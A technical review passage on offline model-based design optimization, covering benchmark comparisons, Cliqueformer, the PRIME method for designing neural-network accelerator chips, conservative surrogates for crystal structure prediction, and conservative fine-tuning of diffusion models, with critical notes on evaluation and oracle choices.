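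Even a researcher who follows the rules sees the benchmark scores before deciding which version of a method to publish. If the researcher redesigns the method because of a poor score, the oracle has influenced it.

### Later comparisons

Recent papers often use only five of the eight tasks, leaving out ChEMBL, NAS and Hopper. Lyu and colleagues did so in March 2026. Qian and colleagues did the same in September 2026, and say they are following other recent studies. The ChEMBL scores are inconsistent and NAS requires training a neural network for every proposal, which are plausible reasons to omit those two. But leaving out Hopper removes the task on which conservative models had their largest lead.

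Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on these five tasks by best-of-128 score. Conservative models had a mean rank of 10.3, plain gradient ascent 12.0 and model inversion networks 14.0. Qian and colleagues' own path-learning method had the best mean rank, 3.1.

| Task | Plain ascent | Model inversion | Conservative | Qian and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.273 | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
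| D'Kitty | 0.853 | 0.939 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Superconductor | 0.510 | 0.464 | 0.460 | 0.535 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.646 | 0.633 | 0.644 | 0.674 |

Conservative models beat plain ascent only on the two robot-body tasks, though the difference on Ant is huge. On the other three tasks, plain ascent does as well or better. The penalty therefore seems to help when search without it would fail badly, and to hold the search back slightly otherwise.

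Mean ranks can also exaggerate small differences. On TF Bind 10, 22 of the 25 methods score between 0.611 and 0.674, while a typical method varies by 0.03 or 0.04 from run to run. TF Bind 8 has little room for improvement because ensemble ascent already scores 0.985 and the best possible sequence scores 1. Most scores for older methods come from an earlier paper rather than new runs.

### Cliqueformer

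Levine's group has since tried to find designs better than those in the data without explicit pessimism. Its earlier theory predicted large gains when it is known which design variables interact. Kuba, Abbeel and Levine (2026), in *Cliqueformer*, show that data alone cannot determine which variables interact, because that depends on how we describe the design. In the function exp((z₁ + z₂)/√2), the two variables interact. If we rotate the axes so that v₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, the same function becomes exp(v₁), which has only one variable and so no interactions. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed, so are the rotated variables, so the distribution of the data gives no reason to prefer either description.

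Kuba and colleagues therefore choose the pattern of interactions first and train a neural network to find a description of the designs that fits it. An encoder turns each design into a list of numbers, which the model splits into small overlapping groups. A small network scores each group, and the model averages these scores to predict the design's score. A decoder turns the numbers back into a design. Training also pushes each group towards a standard normal distribution, so that the data cover a wide range of values in every group. The search runs gradient ascent on the numbers and shrinks them slightly towards zero at each step, to keep every group within the range where data are plentiful.

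Each method generated 1,000 designs, and its score on a task was the average of the ten best. A score of 1 equals the best design in the training data, so the scores are not comparable with those in Design-Bench. Over eight tasks, Cliqueformer averaged 1.36, compared with 0.93 for conservative models and 0.80 for plain ascent. Its advantage over conservative models was clearest on artificial problems with a known structure. As the number of underlying variables rose from 11 to 61, the share of valid designs fell from 72% to 7% for conservative models, but only from 74% to 68% for Cliqueformer.

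The evidence on practical tasks is less convincing. Some of Design-Bench's data had become unavailable, so Kuba and colleagues rebuilt the tasks they used. For Superconductor, they trained a new model on the full dataset, replaced the training scores with its predictions, and used the same model as the oracle. Real measurements therefore enter the task only through that model. The result also depends heavily on one setting. Cliqueformer scored 1.43 with four groups of 21 numbers, but with 40 groups of three, the group size used for most other tasks, it scored only 0.99, below plain ascent's 1.13. Kuba and colleagues say they used larger groups for this task because they greatly improved the result, which an engineer without an oracle would not have known.

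Changing the measure also changes the order of the methods. Cliqueformer ties for first on TF Bind 8 when methods are ranked by the average of their top ten designs, at 1.58. Its best-of-128 score is 1.48, behind conservative models at 1.56. Kuba and colleagues prefer the average because both measures estimate the quality of roughly the top 1% of designs, and a single maximum is noisier.

### Other benchmarks

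Kim and colleagues list more realistic benchmarks among the field's main needs. Their review covers several alternatives to Design-Bench, including Off-MOO-Bench, which has problems with more than one objective, and the Ehrlich functions, which are artificial problems that imitate biological sequence design. When a function's formula is known, anyone can calculate the exact score of any design with very little computation, so the score doesn't depend on a learned model whose errors a search could exploit. Qian and colleagues used two such functions to check every step of a search, which would have taken too much computation on Design-Bench. But Kim and colleagues warn that artificial functions are often too smooth and simple to stand in for real problems. For instance, changing one amino acid in a protein can abruptly change how the protein behaves. The TF Bind tasks combine real measurements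 with an exact oracle, but only because their sequences are short enough for a laboratory to measure all of them.

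## PRIME: designing chips from logged simulations, and later uses of the penalty

Levine and a group of Google researchers applied the conservative penalty to the design of chips that run neural networks. Hardware teams usually search for designs by simulating one candidate after another, and they start again whenever the target applications or the design limits change. In *Data-Driven Offline Optimization for Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2021) introduced PRIME, a method that learns from simulations a team has already run.

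### The chip and the data

An accelerator is a chip specialized for one kind of computation. The accelerators in this work run neural networks on a grid of small processing elements, each with its own memory. A design consists of ten parameters, such as the grid's dimensions, the number of cores, the sizes of several memories and the bandwidth to external memory. Each parameter has a short list of allowed values, which gives 452,760,000 possible designs.

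The goal is to minimize latency, the time the chip takes to run an application, within a limit on chip area. The limit forces a trade-off, because area used for memory is not available for computing units.

Many combinations of parameters are infeasible. In *Offline Optimization for Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, Yazdanbakhsh and Kumar (2022) attribute this to errors in building the chip and failures to compile an application or map it onto the hardware. An infeasible design has no latency to measure, so an ordinary surrogate can't learn from it.

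To create a dataset, Kumar and colleagues simulated a random sample of designs and kept only the slowest feasible ones for training. They used at most 8,000 of these, fewer than one in 50,000 of all possible designs, and added infeasible designs from the same process. Leaving out the faster designs ensured that there were better designs than those in the training data for the method to find, as in Design-Bench.

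### Two penalties

PRIME's surrogate f̂ predicts latency. Its loss is

mean (f̂(x) − y)² − α · mean f̂(x⁻) − β · mean f̂(x°)

where x is a feasible design with measured latency y, x⁻ is an adversarial design, x° is an infeasible design, and α and β set the strengths of the two penalties. Because low latency is good, the minus signs make both penalties raise predictions, whereas conservative objective models lower them.

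The adversarial search also has to change direction. It should look for the designs with the lowest predicted latency, because the dangerous designs are now those whose predictions are too low. The paper's main text and the algorithm in its appendix both describe the search as maximizing the surrogate, but the formula in that algorithm correctly selects the design with the minimum prediction.

The infeasible designs add information that the adversarial penalty lacks, because they are known to be useless, while an adversarial design may turn out to be good. If a chip with many cores and little memory fails to compile, raising its predicted latency steers the search away from similar chips, some of which would probably fail too.

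PRIME searches for designs with a firefly algorithm instead of gradient ascent because the parameters take only listed values. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates and moves each one towards others with better predictions, with some random variation. It needs only the surrogate's predictions, so it can evaluate many candidates with little computation. At the end, Kumar and colleagues simulate 256 proposed designs and take the best.

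The researchers choose PRIME's penalty strengths and other settings without running extra simulations. They hold out the fastest 20% of the dataset, train on the rest, and prefer surrogates that rank the held-out designs correctly. This tests the surrogate on designs faster than those it learned from, although the search goes beyond even the held-out designs. The procedure set several of the penalty strengths to zero, so PRIME did not always use both penalties.

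### Results against online search

Kumar and colleagues compared PRIME with online methods that simulated as many feasible designs as PRIME had in its dataset. PRIME's designs had lower latency, by the factors shown below.

| Setting | Advantage over online search |
|---|---|
| One chip per application, average of nine | 1.54 |
| Several applications on one chip | 1.20 |
| Applications absent from the training data | 1.26 |
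| Other chip architectures | 1.06 |

In the first setting, PRIME's designs also had 2.46 times lower latency on average than the best design in its training data, so it meets the basic requirement that an offline method improve on the best design it was given. It did better than online search on seven applications and worse on two.

The average of 1.54 is misleading because it comes mostly from two speech models. PRIME's chips were 5.8 and 6.6 times as fast as those from evolutionary search on these two models, but only about 1.04 times as fast on average over the other seven applications. These ratios were calculated for this report from the published latencies, and both averages are geometric means.

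The large gains on the speech models probably arose because the logged data pointed towards a kind of design that the online searches missed. The penalties don't explain the gains, since a plain surrogate trained on the same data with neither penalty also beat online search on both models.

Yazdanbakhsh and Kumar compared two chips designed to run all nine applications within 100 mm². PRIME's chip had 64 cores and 2 MB of memory per processing element, whereas the chip from online search had 128 cores and 1 MB. The speech models need a lot of memory, so they ran much faster on PRIME's chip. Two object-detection models and an image-segmentation network, which need more computation, ran slower on it. The average latency of PRIME's chip was 1.35 times lower.

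To handle several applications, the surrogate takes as input both the design and a description of the application, which lists features such as the number of layers of each type and the total number of parameters. One surrogate can then learn from simulations of many applications and predict latencies for a new one. Offline data seem most useful in this setting, because a team can reuse old simulations for an application that nobody has simulated yet.

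### How much simulation PRIME saves

Kumar and colleagues report that PRIME needs 93% less simulation time than online search for single applications and 99% less for several at once. They count the time online search spends in the hardware simulator, but for PRIME they count the time needed to pass designs through the trained surrogate. This leaves out the simulations that produced the dataset and the 256 run at the end.

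How many simulations PRIME saves depends on where its data come from. If online search simulates 8,000 feasible designs and PRIME has a dataset of the same size from earlier projects, PRIME needs only 256 new simulations, or about 97% fewer. If the team has to simulate the dataset first, PRIME needs those 8,000 plus the final 256, which is more than online search. The total also includes the faster designs that Kumar and colleagues simulated and then left out of the dataset, although a real project would have no reason to discard those.

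The claim is therefore reasonable for a company that has years of logs or reuses a dataset across many applications, but it doesn't hold for a single new design problem.

### Whether anyone built the chips

Yazdanbakhsh and Kumar compare PRIME with the EdgeTPU, a Google accelerator that engineers designed mainly for image classification. Under an area limit of 27 mm², PRIME's designs had 2.69 times lower latency on average over the nine applications and used 1.5 times less area. On the three image-classification networks the EdgeTPU was meant for, PRIME's designs had 1.85 times lower latency.

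The EdgeTPU is a real product, but its latencies in this comparison came from an industry simulator tuned to match the hardware. PRIME also had the easier task, since it designed a separate chip for each application, while the EdgeTPU has to run them all. The biggest gain, 11.84 times, was on one of the speech models.

Yazdanbakhsh and Kumar don't report that anyone manufactured a PRIME design. They released the code and dataset, and suggested using PRIME inside an online search or to give the search a good starting point.

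### What later accelerator research did

*ArchGym* (Krishnan, Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), which Yazdanbakhsh also co-wrote, later questioned how to interpret results like PRIME's. It lists PRIME among earlier methods and points out that published gains from offline, Bayesian and reinforcement learning methods might come from careful tuning as much as from the algorithms. The researchers ran more than 21,600 experiments with five search algorithms on several hardware design problems. With the right settings, every algorithm could find a design as good as the best. With 10,000 simulations or fewer, random search was about as good as Bayesian optimization and genetic algorithms.

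Their results make PRIME's smaller gains harder to interpret, although they did not rerun PRIME. For neural network accelerators, the middle half of an algorithm's results varied by as much as 20% across settings. PRIME's average advantage of 4% on seven applications could easily disappear with better tuning of the online search. A sixfold advantage is too large to come from that spread, although different settings might still help a search that is stuck among poor designs to escape.

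Krishnan and colleagues trained random forests to predict the performance of a memory controller, using simulations logged by search algorithms. Prediction error was up to 42 times lower when the data came from several algorithms rather than one.

Other groups have mostly combined logged data with new measurements or used generative models. *DiffuSE* (2025) starts with 1,000 measured designs and allows up to 256 more measurements during the search, each requiring a run of chip-layout software. Yazdanbakhsh and Kumar had suggested a similar combination.

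*DiffAxE* (Ghosh, Moitra and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea behind model inversion networks. Its model takes a target performance and an application and generates designs to match. Ghosh and colleagues argue that running time jumps abruptly between similar designs, so methods that approximate it smoothly will make large errors. PRIME's surrogate still has to predict across those jumps, even though its firefly search doesn't follow gradients. They report designs within 5.45% of the target on average. Their main comparison includes Bayesian optimization and four other accelerator design methods, but not PRIME.

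*Polaris* (2024) found that online methods produced better accelerators than offline ones, and took 35 minutes on average to beat what an offline method called DOSA had found in six hours. This doesn't test PRIME's approach, because the two offline methods were DOSA, which searches a performance formula written by engineers, and random search.

Collecting enough data remains a practical obstacle. *Beacon* (2026) argues that existing offline and online methods need too many samples to apply directly to accelerators that combine several different chips in one package, because each evaluation is resource-intensive. It doesn't include PRIME among its examples of offline methods, but the objection applies to PRIME wherever suitable logs don't exist.

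### Crystal structures

Levine's group also used the penalty to predict how atoms are arranged in a crystal. The design is a crystal structure for a given chemical formula, and the score is its formation energy, which should be as low as possible. *Latent Conservative Objective Models for Data-Driven Crystal Structure Prediction* (Qi, Geng and colleagues, 2023) first trains an encoder that turns a structure into a list of numbers and a decoder that turns the numbers back into a structure. It then trains a conservative surrogate on the numbers, raising the predicted energy of adversarial designs. Finally, it runs 50 steps of gradient descent on the numbers to lower the predicted energy. Since the decoder has learned from stable crystals, it should mostly return plausible structures.

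The penalty's benefit is clearest in a comparison on 26 compounds. Searching with the conservative surrogate, which was trained with the penalty, led to an energy close to the known minimum for 16 of them, while searching with a plain surrogate, trained without it, did so for only 5. Generating a structure with the decoder and no search succeeded for 6. Across a larger set of compounds, the plain surrogate usually led to structures with higher energy than the random ones it started from.

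The success test was fairly lenient because any energy within 20% of the minimum counted, which a different structure could achieve. The comparison with earlier methods is also inexact because some of their results were judged by manual inspection instead of the energy threshold.

Qi and colleagues report that their method optimizes a structure in two seconds, compared with 80 seconds for an earlier learned method and 70,000 for a search that simulates every candidate. But in their tests they used a simulator to prepare a stable starting structure for each compound. They also took the number of atoms from the known best structure, and a chemist working on a new compound would not know that number.

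### Fine-tuning diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images or sequences by starting from noise and removing it gradually. Researchers can fine-tune one to produce designs that a learned reward model scores highly, but then the diffusion model can exploit the reward model's errors just as a direct search would. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, address this with two penalties. They fine-tune the model to maximize

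mean [r̂(x) − ĝ(x)] − α · KL(p‖p_pre)

Here r̂ is the learned reward, ĝ estimates its uncertainty, and KL measures how far the fine-tuned distribution p has moved from the original distribution p_pre. The KL penalty discourages invalid designs, but r̂ can still overestimate valid designs that are unlike those with measured scores. The uncertainty penalty discourages those designs.

Unlike PRIME, this approach is conservative without training on adversarial designs. One version trains several reward models on resampled data and uses the lowest prediction. If three models predict 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for an unfamiliar design, its score is 0.4.

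Uehara and colleagues prove that the ideal result gives each design a probability proportional to

p_pre(x) · exp((r̂(x) − ĝ(x))/α)

Suppose two designs are equally likely under the original model. One has a predicted reward of 0.9 with uncertainty 0.5, and the other has 0.6 with uncertainty 0.1. With α = 0.1 and no uncertainty penalty, the fine-tuned model would generate the first design about 20 times as often as the second. With the penalty, it generates the second about 2.7 times as often as the first.

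The accompanying guarantee assumes that, with high probability, the reward model's error is at most ĝ on every valid design. An engineer can't verify this from the dataset.

Uehara and colleagues tested the method on DNA sequences that control gene activity, RNA sequences that affect protein production, and images. In all three, its designs had higher true scores than those from the same fine-tuning without the uncertainty penalty. For DNA and RNA, though, the "true" score came from another neural network, trained on a separate part of the data. They also used a limited number of these true scores to choose settings such as the penalty strength, so the test was not fully offline.

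The image test shows that the oracle can be exploited as well. The standard model for judging how attractive an image is gave high scores to nearly identical pictures, regardless of the prompt. Uehara and colleagues therefore used a second model to check for the requested object and scored the image zero if the object was missing.
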